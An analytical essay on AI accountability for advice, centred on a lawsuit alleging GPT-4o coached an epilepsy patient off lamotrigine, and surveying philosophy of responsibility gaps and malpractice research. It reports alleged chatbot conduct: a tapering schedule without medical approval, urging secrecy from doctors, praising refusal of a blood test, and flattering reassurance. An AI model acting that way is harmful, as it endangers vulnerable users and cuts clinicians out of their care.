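# Whether conversational AI can be made to take responsibility for its influence on people

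## What a clinician answers for and a chatbot does not

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, are programs that reply to messages in ordinary language. People use them for homework, code and letters, but many also ask them whether to stop taking a drug, leave a partner, or go on living. Before chatbots, some people kept such questions to themselves, while others asked a friend or a clinician (a licensed professional such as a doctor, psychologist or therapist). A clinician who advises badly may have to explain the advice to the patient, a licensing board or a court. A chatbot can influence a person much as a clinician does, but it does not face these consequences. Lawyers, engineers and philosophers disagree about whether anything can remove this asymmetry.

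### The Wan case

A lawsuit filed on 27 October 2026 shows the asymmetry in unusual detail because reporters could read the chat history, which ran to more than 270,000 messages, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death*. Qun Wan and Meiqin Xu sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco over the death of their daughter, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had had epilepsy since she was 14. In November 2025 Amazon told her it would eliminate her job. She feared that lamotrigine, her anti-seizure drug, was slowing her speech and thinking just when she had to do well in interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it.

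The replies at first recommended medical supervision. Then, her parents allege, GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model she used, drew up a day-by-day schedule that cut her dose from 400 milligrams to nothing in about 25 days. No doctor had approved it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* adds the allegation that the chatbot urged her to hide the plan from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have exposed it. As the dose fell, she described confusion, lost time and, on 9 February, a seizure. She raised worries about the reduction at least 158 times. Some replies referred her to a medical professional, but many did not, even some about alarming symptoms, and one told her she had "absolutely no need to worry". She died on or about 12 February. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy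 (SUDEP).

Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told The New York Times that he would not even have considered lowering the drug for a patient like her. "That would be malpractice for me," he said (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Woman dies after ChatGPT allegedly advised her to reduce epilepsy medication*). OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. He added that newer models are better at spotting when a situation may need urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

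The claims are unproven, and causation will be hard to settle. NDTV's *Woman Dies After Allegedly Reducing Epilepsy Medication On ChatGPT's Advice* explains that researchers do not fully understand how SUDEP happens. Uncontrolled seizures are an important risk factor, but stopping a drug does not automatically lead to SUDEP. The low level of lamotrigine in Wan's blood is consistent with the account that she tapered the drug, but it does not show what she would have done without a chatbot. The chatbot was also not always the first to suggest secrecy. In May 2025 Wan asked whether she could cut a different medicine, an antidepressant, without telling the doctor, and the chatbot replied that she absolutely could.

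### The neurologist and the chatbot

Nicholas Poolos, Bowen Wan's neurologist, owed her a duty of care in his own name and can be asked why she was on 400 milligrams of lamotrigine. Nobody is answerable in that way for the 25-day schedule. Her parents have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, but she was not a patient of either. OpenAI works with doctors to test its models, but those doctors were not treating her either. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer whose firm represents the Wan family, said of an earlier case, involving a pastor called Scott Winters, that ChatGPT had acted like a medical authority while having "none of the responsibility". MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026) reports both this complaint and Pusateri's answer that ChatGPT is not a doctor. The two statements are compatible, and together they come close to defining the asymmetry between a clinician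 and a chatbot.

(The missing person is a feature of how the public uses the software, and need not be a feature of the software. A neurologist may also consult a language model, and there Practical Neurology (2026) asks for physician oversight, proper documentation and independent clinical judgement. Someone with a name then stands between the output and the patient.)

A clinician also needs a licence to practise, and a medical board can suspend or revoke it. ChatGPT has no licence, and the Wan family make this a separate claim in their lawsuit, accusing OpenAI of practising medicine without one. For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to losing a licence is the withdrawal of its model. *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, from IBTimes UK, reports that OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o on 29 January and removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February, a day after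 Wan's estimated death. But a company that retires one model can keep answering the same people's medical questions with the next.

The contrast is weakest for liability, a legal duty to pay or otherwise make good for harm. Poolos would face a malpractice claim for advice like this. OpenAI is a provider, the company that trains or operates a chatbot and offers it to the public. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* lists claims against it of negligence and defective product design, as well as the one about the licence. In an order of 3 February 2026 in the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the California judge Stephen Murphy dealt with a petition to coordinate a group of other suits against the company. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design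 With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) summarises their charge, which is that the company advertised a safe product although its design put children and other vulnerable people in danger. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) analyses those eight complaints together with five from private plaintiffs. Benjamin Schenck, another of the Wan family's lawyers, says the aim is to "create a cost" for people who do not put safety first in product design, a remark that EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice* takes from a local broadcaster. Any such cost would fall on the company, because GPT-4o cannot pay it.

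Wan contacted ChatGPT far more often than any patient contacts a neurologist. In 2025 she averaged more than 1,500 messages a week, sometimes late into the night, as The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) reports. A doctor commenting on the case in HealthDay's *A Doctor's Take* (2026) argues that an AI system does not know a patient's full history, cannot ask detailed questions and cannot examine anyone. The last point is right for a text conversation, but the other two seem too strong, since a chatbot can ask any number of questions and this one had received years of her life in writing. However, its only information about her was what she chose to type, whereas a doctor at a follow-up visit can notice slurred speech or order a blood test that contradicts the patient. Clinicians also schedule and initiate follow-up, while ChatGPT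 in this case only replied when a message arrived. It did not follow up when Wan's messages stopped on 11 February, but her father kept telephoning.

A worried clinician can do more than talk. Poolos could have rung her, called a colleague or sent an ambulance. A chatbot's provider seems to have the beginnings of this power in automatic monitoring. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) reports these figures from the complaint. But a flag has no effect until the provider connects it to an action. Software can act outside a conversation. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI was rolling out autonomous agents inside ChatGPT. The actions a chatbot can take when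 a user is in danger therefore depend largely on what its provider builds and permits.

The remaining question is whether a clinician or a chatbot learns from the result. A neurologist who hears that a patient has died after a change of dose will probably think about it the next time somebody asks to come off a drug. Such experience may improve clinicians, but that is an empirical question and less certain than it sounds. Whether a chatbot learns depends on how its model comes to behave as it does.

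### How a model learns, and when it stops

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. In the first stage a training program runs through an enormous quantity of text, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The program then nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of

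$$-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}).$$

After enough of this training, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage. It is still not much of an adviser, because it may well continue a question with another question.

To turn it into one, providers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model toward replies that people rate highly. It goes roughly like this:

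1. People see two replies, $A$ and $B$, to the same message and mark the one they prefer.
2. Engineers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score $r$. They fit the scores so that the probability of a person preferring $A$ is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the scores are equal the probability is 50%. If $A$ is ahead by 2, it is about 88%.
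3. The chat model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the chat model's weights toward the kind that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started with.

Providers also use written rules and automatic checks on mathematics and code. But the standard method scores the reply without accounting for what happens in the user's life after the conversation. A rater who looked at an encouraging answer about lamotrigine would be rating how the answer read.

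The provider then releases the model. It is now a deployed model, which means a trained model in public use whose weights do not change during conversations. The weights stay fixed partly because generating a reply only reads them, and changing them takes a separate training computation. Providers also keep them fixed as a precaution. One set of weights serves a huge number of people, so a lesson from one conversation would alter the replies to everybody else. It might leak what the first user had written, and a group of pranksters could teach the model whatever they wanted. The provider's safety tests also cover a fixed version, so if the weights drifted, the test results would soon no longer apply to the model in use.

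Providers sometimes train new models partly on old conversations, so a new model can learn from what earlier users said. According to the complaint, Wan's last exchange was about pain in her head, and the chatbot replied that the pain was "not dangerous". But as training data, the transcript would only be a worried question followed by a reassuring answer, with no sign that she died. Somebody would have to find out about her death and add it to the record before a new model could learn from it.

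A chatbot's memory features are different from learning. When ChatGPT "remembers" something, ordinary software saves a note and adds it to the model's input in a later conversation, while the model's weights stay the same. According to the Raine complaint, ChatGPT's memory had stored that Adam was 16 and that he called it his "primary lifeline". Such notes are equivalent to a clinician's chart for a patient. They can change the next reply to the same user, though they may fail to, as Adam's parents allege, and they don't affect replies to other users. Even if the software had stored a note of Wan's seizure on 9 February, GPT-4o would have been just as likely as before to write a schedule for someone else.

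### How many people ask

OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week, a figure IBTimes UK repeats, and in January 2026 it opened a dedicated space for these questions, ChatGPT Health. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* (2026) cites West Health-Gallup findings that one in four Americans uses AI for health information, and that about 14 million have skipped seeing a healthcare provider because of what a chatbot told them. For that visit, the chatbot took the clinician's place. Not all of these people necessarily came to harm, since some visits are unnecessary, and the survey figure does not separate those from the rest.

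At this scale, even a tiny failure rate affects many people. If, purely for illustration, one in 100,000 of those 300 million received advice as bad as Wan allegedly did, that would be 3,000 people a week. The errors would also have a common cause. A neurologist with a mistaken belief about lamotrigine endangers his own patients, but the neurologist down the corridor probably does not share it. A model's bad disposition affects every similar conversation until the provider notices. A shared cause also means, more hopefully, that one correction can reach everyone at once.

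### The argument

People who think that the asymmetry settles the matter have something like this in mind:

1. Advice is safe to rely on only if its consequences return to the adviser.
2. They return to clinicians.
3. They do not return to a deployed model.
4. Neither law, training nor design can make them return.

Therefore a chatbot should not be relied on as a clinician is.

This conclusion still allows people to use ChatGPT to understand a leaflet or prepare for an appointment, which are uses that OpenAI itself recommends. OpenAI also comes close to conceding the conclusion when it says publicly that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. But people rely on ChatGPT anyway, and the chat logs in Wan's case contain praise for no longer "relying on a doctor's prescription".

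The conclusion about chatbots follows from premises 1, 3 and 4. Premise 2 is included so that the same reasoning doesn't count against clinicians too. If clinicians face consequences late and only in some cases, then either they are less safe to rely on than we suppose or premise 1 is too strict.

Consequences can also "return" to a clinician in three different senses. They can return as a penalty, such as a lawsuit or the loss of a licence, as information, when the patient comes back and the clinician learns something, or as a demand that the clinician give reasons. Someone who favours liability and someone who favours better training data may therefore both say that they are closing the gap but mean different things. The power to act outside the conversation is not a return in any of these senses, since a doctor who calls an ambulance changes the outcome before there is anything to return.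 A chatbot with that power might be much safer while the asymmetry remained the same, which is some reason to doubt premise 1.

Another, plainer reason is that doctors rely every day on printed dosage tables, even though only the publisher can face consequences for errors. The publisher can be sued, hears about mistakes and prints a corrected edition. If the publisher's accountability is enough, the adviser that matters in premise 1 may be the provider rather than the model, and premise 3, though true, is irrelevant. The comparison is imperfect because a pharmacologist can check a whole table before it is printed, while nobody can check in advance everything a chatbot will write to a frightened person.

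## What taking responsibility means, and whether a model can do it

When people say that a deployed model does not bear the consequences of what it says, they might be describing a problem that engineers or lawmakers could fix. They might also mean that a model is the wrong kind of thing to bear consequences, in which case no change to the model would help. Deciding between these readings requires distinguishing the senses of "responsibility", because a model comes much closer to meeting some than others.

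### Seven senses of the word

GPT-4o allegedly wrote a 25-day schedule for Bowen Wan. If the allegations are true, the model was causally responsible for her death, because causal responsibility only requires contributing to an outcome. Storms are causally responsible for deaths in the same sense.

Role responsibility comes with a job. A nurse is responsible for the drug round whether or not anything goes wrong. ChatGPT did an adviser's work for Wan, but nobody had appointed it, and an appointment would not have been enough, because a duty can pass only to somebody who can accept it. A hospital that installs a smoke alarm still has the duty to protect its patients from fire.

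Philosophers distinguish three senses in which we judge someone responsible. In 1996 Gary Watson separated attributability from accountability, and in 2011 David Shoemaker added answerability. An act is attributable to a person if it expresses what she values or cares about. She is answerable for it if she is open to a demand for her reasons and can give and revise them. She is accountable for it if she is open to blame, sanction or a demand for amends. In most adults the three go together, but a person can be responsible in one sense and not another. A psychopath's cruelty may express his character even if he cannot see why another person's pain is a reason not to be cruel, and Shoemaker doubts that such a man is accountable.

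A model can have attributability in a thin sense. Some chatbots show sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. If GPT-4o flattered people in many conversations, its alleged praise of Wan for refusing a blood test was in character, and we learn something about the model from it, much as we learn from a bite that a dog is prone to biting. It is harder to say whether the praise expressed anything the model cared about.

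Liability needs no character at all. A legislature could attach it to anything that can own property, but a model owns nothing.

Finally, taking responsibility is something a person does. David Enoch (2012) uses the well-known example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver is not to blame, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on. Enoch argues that he can and should take responsibility, and that doing so changes his moral position roughly as a promise would, because the family can then expect an explanation and an apology from him. People can take responsibility in this way only for things at the edge of their own agency, which Enoch calls its penumbra, so a passer-by could not do it in the driver's place. Elinor Mason (2019) makes a related case about people who are close to each other. Someone who forgets something important to a friend,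 meaning no harm, may still owe it to the friend to take responsibility for the lapse, because refusing would put the friendship in doubt.

When a driver says "I take full responsibility" after a crash, the driver takes on a duty to answer to the family when they call the next week. A chatbot can easily produce the same sentence, but nobody acquires a new duty as a result.

### Whether a model can answer for its advice

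Answerability looks more promising. When a user asks a chatbot why it recommended something, it gives reasons at once, often better organized than a tired doctor's, and revises them if the user objects. Most philosophers writing about this in 2026 still hesitate or refuse to call it answerability.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model cannot take responsibility. He says that responsibility requires an agent who bears commitments, attributes its actions to itself, and has thoughts that are about things in their own right, not just because other people interpret them that way. He holds that a mapping from inputs to probabilities fully describes a language model, and that drawing a reply at random from those probabilities is not a choice. He is right about randomness, but this only counts against the view that randomness makes the model free. His point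 about the mapping seems weaker. A neuroscientist might one day describe Nicholas Poolos's brain as a mapping from inputs to probabilities, and Poolos would still have had reasons for prescribing 400 milligrams. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, would say that both descriptions can be true. Keshet rejects functionalism, so the dispute depends on a question about minds that philosophers have long failed to settle.

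*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) locates the difficulty in the relation between the speakers, which is easier to check. It uses an idea, mainly from Robert Brandom, that speaking meaningfully is taking part in a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which the players keep score of each other's commitments. If a doctor says that a drug is safe, the patient may hold her to it, ask for the evidence, and trust her less if the evidence is bad. On this view, a commitment exists because people on both sides assess each other. A user can keep score of a chatbot too, but her score doesn't carry over to its other conversations. A doctor who admits that her reason was bad is expected not to act on it with later patients, while a chatbot's revision ends with the conversation unless ordinary software saves a note of it.

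A chatbot's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its reply, but an investigator can test them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) says that it is practically impossible to explain precisely why a model produced one string of words and not another. We can't read a neurologist's synapses either, so we question him and check whether his stated reasons fit what he does in other cases. An investigator can do the same with a model, and in one respect more easily. If the chatbot says that it approved a taper because the steps were small, she can make the steps large, run the same weights again and see whether the reply changes. If it doesn't, the size of the steps was not the reason for the approval.

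So a model seems to meet about half of the definition. It can give and revise reasons within a conversation, and people can test them, but nothing holds it to the revision afterwards. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) assigns the missing half to a human principal, the party on whose behalf an AI system acts. The principal must be able to express the system's purpose as reasons rather than as an opaque optimisation target. A reward model's score is close to such a target. "People rated replies like this one highly" explains why a model gave an answer about lamotrigine but doesn't justify the answer. The paper also says that the principal should be asked to answer for what happened before being blamed, and that blame is appropriate only if the principal can neither justify nor excuse it.

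### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Blaming the humans is harder than it looks, according to an argument from 2004 about machines that learn. It introduced the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which someone seems to deserve blame although nobody meets the conditions for it. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, reasons roughly like this:

1. We can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, and control requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives.
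2. With an ordinary machine somebody has control. It is the operator while the machine works as the manual describes, and otherwise the manufacturer.
3. With a learning machine nobody has enough of it. The makers do not write its behaviour line by line, cannot read it off the weights, and cannot predict what the machine will pick up from its surroundings.
4. Often no human expert can supervise the machine, because it is too fast, has better information than the expert, or works where there are no experts.
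5. Society will not give such machines up.

Matthias concludes that some of the harm done by learning machines will be nobody's responsibility. His examples include a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and a program that diagnoses lung cancer in districts without a senior pathologist. In a footnote, he rejects the idea of having a doctor check each diagnosis, because if there were a doctor for every machine, nobody would need the machine. The same objection applies to chatbots, since many people turn to one because no clinician is awake, affordable or willing to listen for as long.

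Matthias's claim about learning machines fits conversational models less well. He has in mind machines that keep changing while they work, so that nobody can check even indirectly what they contain. A deployed model does not change, so its provider can put as many test questions as it likes to the version the public will use. Part of the problem remains, because a long conversation affects the model's replies and nobody can test every conversation people will have. But a person can be to blame without foreseeing the particular harm, as a landlord can who leaves a staircase unlit without knowing who will fall. OpenAI could not have predicted the schedule for Bowen Wan, but it could certainly have predicted that some users would want to come off a drug, and that a model inclined to agree with them might help.

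Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky kind of lift without proper warnings, but he calls that a different point. For a chatbot, that kind of responsibility is most of what is at issue. He also says that a statistic about how often lifts work properly doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility, because it is no guarantee against errors. That may be true of one lift, but a chatbot provider with hundreds of millions of users that knows its rate of dangerous answers also knows that some people will receive them. If it goes ahead, it has made a decision, and we can ask for its reasons.

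### Replies to the gap

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He treats holding responsible as a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of entity. His *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021) examines in which ways we can and cannot hold machines responsible. People do show this flexibility when they demand explanations from companies, complain to chatbots and campaign for the withdrawal of models. They may not get what they want from these practices, though, and Tigard's opponents can argue that a flexible practice may continue after it has stopped serving its purpose.

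Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the two sides are repeating an older disagreement. In 1962 P. F. Strawson described holding people responsible as a matter of "reactive attitudes" such as resentment and gratitude. If responsibility is about those attitudes, a harm for which there is nobody to resent creates a responsibility gap, but the gap is much smaller if responsibility is mainly about who must explain, repair and prevent such harms.

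*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a culpability gap, which opens when everyone involved in a wrong has a legitimate excuse, for example because nobody could have foreseen or prevented a crash. A "moral accountability" gap, which corresponds to a gap in what this report calls answerability, opens when people cannot explain their conduct to one another, as when a doctor relies on an opaque program and cannot tell her patient the grounds for a diagnosis. A public accountability gap opens when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens because a contractor's data analysts now make the real choices. An active responsibility gap opens when the people who build or use a system are not aware, able or motivated enough to prevent harm.

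Only the public gap seems remote from Wan's case, and it would matter as soon as a health service adopted such a chatbot. The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to overlook because it comes before the harm. Benjamin Schenck, the Wan family's lawyer, wants to "create a cost", which is in effect an attempt to close that gap through liability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would warn him against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough by themselves. They also point out that culpability gaps are older than machine learning. Bureaucracies have long caused harm through the actions of so many people that no single person was clearly to blame, and a provider with separate teams for training, testing and marketing has that problem whatever its software does.

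In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher thinks that gaps in compensation are fairly easy to fill, because the law can make companies pay without proof of fault or set up an insurance fund. But people who suffer harm also look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished in proportion to wrongdoing and blame, including some who had said they favoured deterrence. Danaher expects machines to cause more harm as they act more independently. The machines lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers, who work in large teams, each deserve only a small share of the blame for behaviour they did not expect, so the desire for retribution has no fitting target.

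A retributivist could answer that if nobody deserves punishment, there is nothing wrong with punishing nobody. Danaher accepts this but worries that the public will still want to punish someone and will make a scapegoat of some engineer. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further and tries to discredit retributive intuitions. Danaher has since argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that we should sometimes welcome such gaps, because some choices are terrible whoever makes them and a machine can relieve people of the burden of making them. He may be right, but tapering an anti-seizure drug against all medical advice is not such a choice.

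The retribution gap also exists only if the makers could not have expected the behaviour. By January 2026, when Wan asked about her dose, the Raine complaint had been public for months. It concerned suicide rather than medication, but it also described a chatbot that went along with a vulnerable user through a very long exchange. If the allegations in that complaint and those of the Wan family are true, the makers could by then less plausibly claim to be surprised.

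### Whether anything is a cost to a model

Many people have a simpler reason for denying that a model can be accountable. They argue that a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, and nothing is bad for a model. It doesn't fear losing a licence or worry about a patient, and it loses nothing it values if its provider deletes it. Robert Sparrow argued similarly about autonomous weapons in 2007, saying that we can hold responsible only what we can punish, and that we cannot punish a machine that cannot suffer.

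A functionalist might say that a penalty need not cause suffering, as long as it leads a system to avoid the conduct that brought it on. A low score in training need not meet even that definition, because training can make a kind of reply less likely without the model foreseeing the score, disliking it or trying to escape it. Some experimenters threaten or reward models in the prompt, and a model may write as though it feared deletion, but a change in its reply would show only that the words of the prompt had an effect.

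The argument from feelings looks much weaker when applied to corporations, which have no feelings but which we still blame, fine and expect to make amends. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) counts something as an intentional agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and a capacity to act on both. Social scientists explain what firms and states do by treating them as such agents, and List thinks that when an explanation like this is indispensable, we have provisional grounds for thinking the agency is real. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that an organised group can bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of its members, and he tentatively suggests that AI systems could also be responsible under certain conditions.

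GPT-4o might pass this test for intentional agency, since someone who predicted its replies by assuming that it wanted to please Wan would probably have done quite well. But List says that moral agency requires more, and he does not claim that present systems have it. The parallel between AI and collective agents can also be used to argue against responsibility for both, and List notes that Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny moral responsibility to robots and collective agents alike.

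The comparison does show that feelings may not be what a model is missing. A fine is a cost to OpenAI because the company has money, has plans for the money, and will still exist next year to change its ways. Its directors can read a judgment and reorganise a department. GPT-4o had no money and no plans that outlasted a conversation, and it could not reorganise anything. (A company also contains people who do feel things, and this may be carrying more of the weight than List's theory suggests. After the financial crisis of 2008, Danaher recalls, the public was not content with fines on banks and wanted to see bankers punished.)

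If this is right, it is hard to hold a model accountable partly because of how companies happen to build chatbots. Someone could instead give a system a budget, lasting goals and the ability to learn from its losses. Taking money from its account would then penalize it as a fine penalizes a firm. But this would be an odd design for a medical adviser, because an adviser with its own funds to protect has a motive to hide its mistakes.

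List proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have made them moral agents or an arrangement transfers liability to another party. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, finds the demand for moral AI too onerous. It adds that transferring liability fills a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding that party responsible. An insurer, for example, can pay for a burnt house without being guilty of the fire.

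### Who would be punished

Suppose a judge ordered OpenAI to retrain GPT-4o as punishment for the schedule. The punishment would have to reach whatever wrote it. The weights are an obvious candidate, but the same weights also gave sound answers to millions of other people. Retraining also changes the weights. If that exact set of weights is responsible, retraining produces a different set that didn't write the schedule and leaves the original in a backup. If whatever is responsible can survive some change to the weights, someone has to specify how much.

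The culprit may be the persona, the character a user meets, with its name, its manner and the facts it seems to remember. Wan would presumably have named this character as her adviser. But a provider can move a persona to new weights, and ChatGPT kept its name after OpenAI removed GPT-4o. A provider can also keep the weights and change the persona by rewriting its standing instructions, so punishing the persona would not reliably punish the weights, or vice versa.

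The single conversation is the best candidate for the adviser, because the epilepsy, the interviews and the dose came together only there. But that conversation is over. Someone could reopen the transcript, add the news of Wan's death and generate a hundred replies. If sixty expressed remorse and forty defended the schedule, it would be unclear which of them was the adviser's.

These questions hardly arise with a doctor, because the same person wrote the prescription, remembers it, has the character that led to it and attends the hearing. Bertina and Shakeri conclude that a model has no moral history of its own. We can say that a human counsellor keeps making the same mistake, and expect her to reform, but for a model they find only statistical patterns across many calls. Those patterns matter more than they allow. A model's tendency to give bad advice on medication is easier to measure than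 any doctor's, because the same weights answer everyone, and it is an excellent reason to withdraw the model, though it gives us no one to reproach.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the punishment. Retribution requires punishing the culprit, and deterrence requires someone who can anticipate the penalty, but correction and prevention require neither. Retraining corrects a model's behavior, and removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT prevented it from advising anyone else there. Both are worth doing, but there is no need to call them punishment.

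### Advice with no subject behind it

Bertina and Shakeri call the resulting relation "advisory intimacy without a subject". They distinguish three meanings of "subject": the companion the user experiences, who seems to remember and to care; an agent in the technical sense, with lasting goals and beliefs; and the party to whom law or morality can assign obligations. A chatbot user experiences the companion vividly, but Bertina and Shakeri think that no agent corresponds to it and that the obligations are spread among developers, operators, regulators and the user.

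They describe four illusions that sustain the user's relationship with the AI. The user feels that she has understood her problem because the reply set it out neatly, and she takes the reply for a neutral consensus. She also feels cared for, and believes that she is in full control because she can always ignore the answer, although research on algorithmic advice suggests that it sways people even when they know the system makes mistakes. They present much of this as a hypothesis still to be tested. Some of the studies they cite fit it. In one, participants rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 problems from newspaper advice columns above the columnists' own, yet mostly still preferred to take their own problems to a human. Another found that people regard human advisers as more responsible than algorithmic ones. Users may therefore notice some of what an AI adviser lacks, and it is unclear how far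 the illusion of a caring companion survives when they do.

The phrase "without a subject" is also slightly overstated. Bertina and Shakeri say that responsible organisations stand in the background, and Wan's parents had no trouble finding a defendant. But the phrase correctly implies that the adviser a user trusts is not the party who can be held accountable, whereas Wan's neurologist was both. *Answerable*, an essay by a psychotherapist, begins with accountability from the clinician's side. The therapist signs for liability insurance on starting to practise, without expecting to fail. The profession requires this because it assumes that errors will happen and that somebody must answer for them. The essay describes this accountability as a frame for the work rather than a punishment. It adds that patients feel the frame even when they do not know it exists, a psychoanalytic claim for which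 it offers no evidence.

### Four hard cases

A chatbot that has given bad advice will often apologise when a user points this out. When people apologise, they admit the wrong, express regret and promise to do better. A chatbot's admission can be useful too, since "my earlier answer about your dose was wrong" might save a life. Its promise is less useful. Bertina and Shakeri call a model's promise not to repeat a mistake "technically empty", which is nearly right, although within the same conversation the apology stays in the model's input and can change what it writes next. The expression of regret may do harm if it persuades the user that someone has dealt with the matter. Danaher describes studies in which people blamed robots more when the robots looked more human, and he warns that manufacturers could exploit this to deflect blame from themselves. An apologetic chatbot could deflect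 blame in the same way. In its statement about Wan's case, OpenAI expressed sympathy but took no responsibility.

If a family complains and the provider retrains its model to refuse to draw up tapering schedules, the information has gone back to the provider rather than to the model. A complaint about a dosage table goes to its publisher in the same way, and nobody thinks the corrected table has reformed. The retraining may satisfy a family who wanted to protect other patients, but a family who wanted to know why the old model told their daughter not to worry still has no answer. It may even make an answer harder to get if the provider does not keep the old version for investigators.

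A company might go further and declare that it will answer for every reply as if an employee had written it. Enoch's account seems to allow this, because the replies of a model that a company trained and sells lie well within the penumbra of the company's agency. It would then be clear whom to ask for an explanation, whatever courts might otherwise decide about who pays. Danaher considers a similar rule, modelled on military commanders' responsibility for their troops. He thinks it would encourage caution before release, and that it would be fairer to blame people who had accepted the rule in advance. Under such a rule, the company could explain why it trained the model as it did, and why 158 expressions of worry did not set off an alarm. But it could not explain the advice as Poolos could explain his prescription, because nobody at the company had ever considered Wan's case.

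Medical training is hard to reconcile with the view that the consequences of advice must fall on the adviser. A junior doctor sees the patient, and the supervising consultant answers for the work. We rely on such arrangements every day, and they would remain safe if the junior doctor never felt guilt and could not be sued, but not if the consultant stopped reading the notes. Unlike a model, the junior doctor remembers last week's mistake and will one day supervise others. But the patient is protected mostly because the consultant knows about her and can overrule the junior doctor. A provider that wanted to take the consultant's role would need to know what its model was telling people while there was still time to change it.

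## Whether consequences make human clinicians better

The case against relying on chatbots depends on two assumptions, that clinicians experience the consequences of their advice and that this makes the advice safer. Researchers have been testing both for decades. The results differ for penalties and for information about outcomes, and a clinician can receive either without the other. A therapist can see a patient's scores worsen every week without any threat to her licence, and a surgeon may learn very little from a claim that an insurer settles years after the operation.

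### Lawsuits and the quality of care

About 31% of American physicians have been sued for malpractice, and more than 70% of those suits end without a payment (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*). Most physicians carry insurance, so a suit harms them mainly through lost time, stress and damage to their reputation.

If the threat of a malpractice claim improved care, care should be better where the threat is greater. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies that tested for this pattern, using measures of the threat such as insurance premiums, past claims and legal limits on damages. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found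 evidence of an association. In obstetrics, nine studies found no association and seven found limited evidence of one. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine their results into an estimate of how much liability helps.

A count like this can hide a real effect. An editorial in the same issue, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), argues that combining subtle changes in state law with premiums and claims may have biased the review toward finding no effect. It also says that physicians understand the law poorly and hardly respond to real differences in their legal risk. This criticism of the review is fair, but it also weakens the case for improving care by adjusting the law, since doctors can't respond to changes they haven't noticed.

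These studies mostly compare more liability with less. The closest thing to a test of no liability comes from the American military. Active-duty patients cannot sue over care at a military hospital but can sue over care at a civilian one, and their relatives can sue in either place. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, along with base hospital closures that changed where patients went, to estimate that immunity from suit reduces inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Military doctors presumably still had licences, colleagues and superior officers, so the result doesn't show what doctors would do if they answered to nobody.

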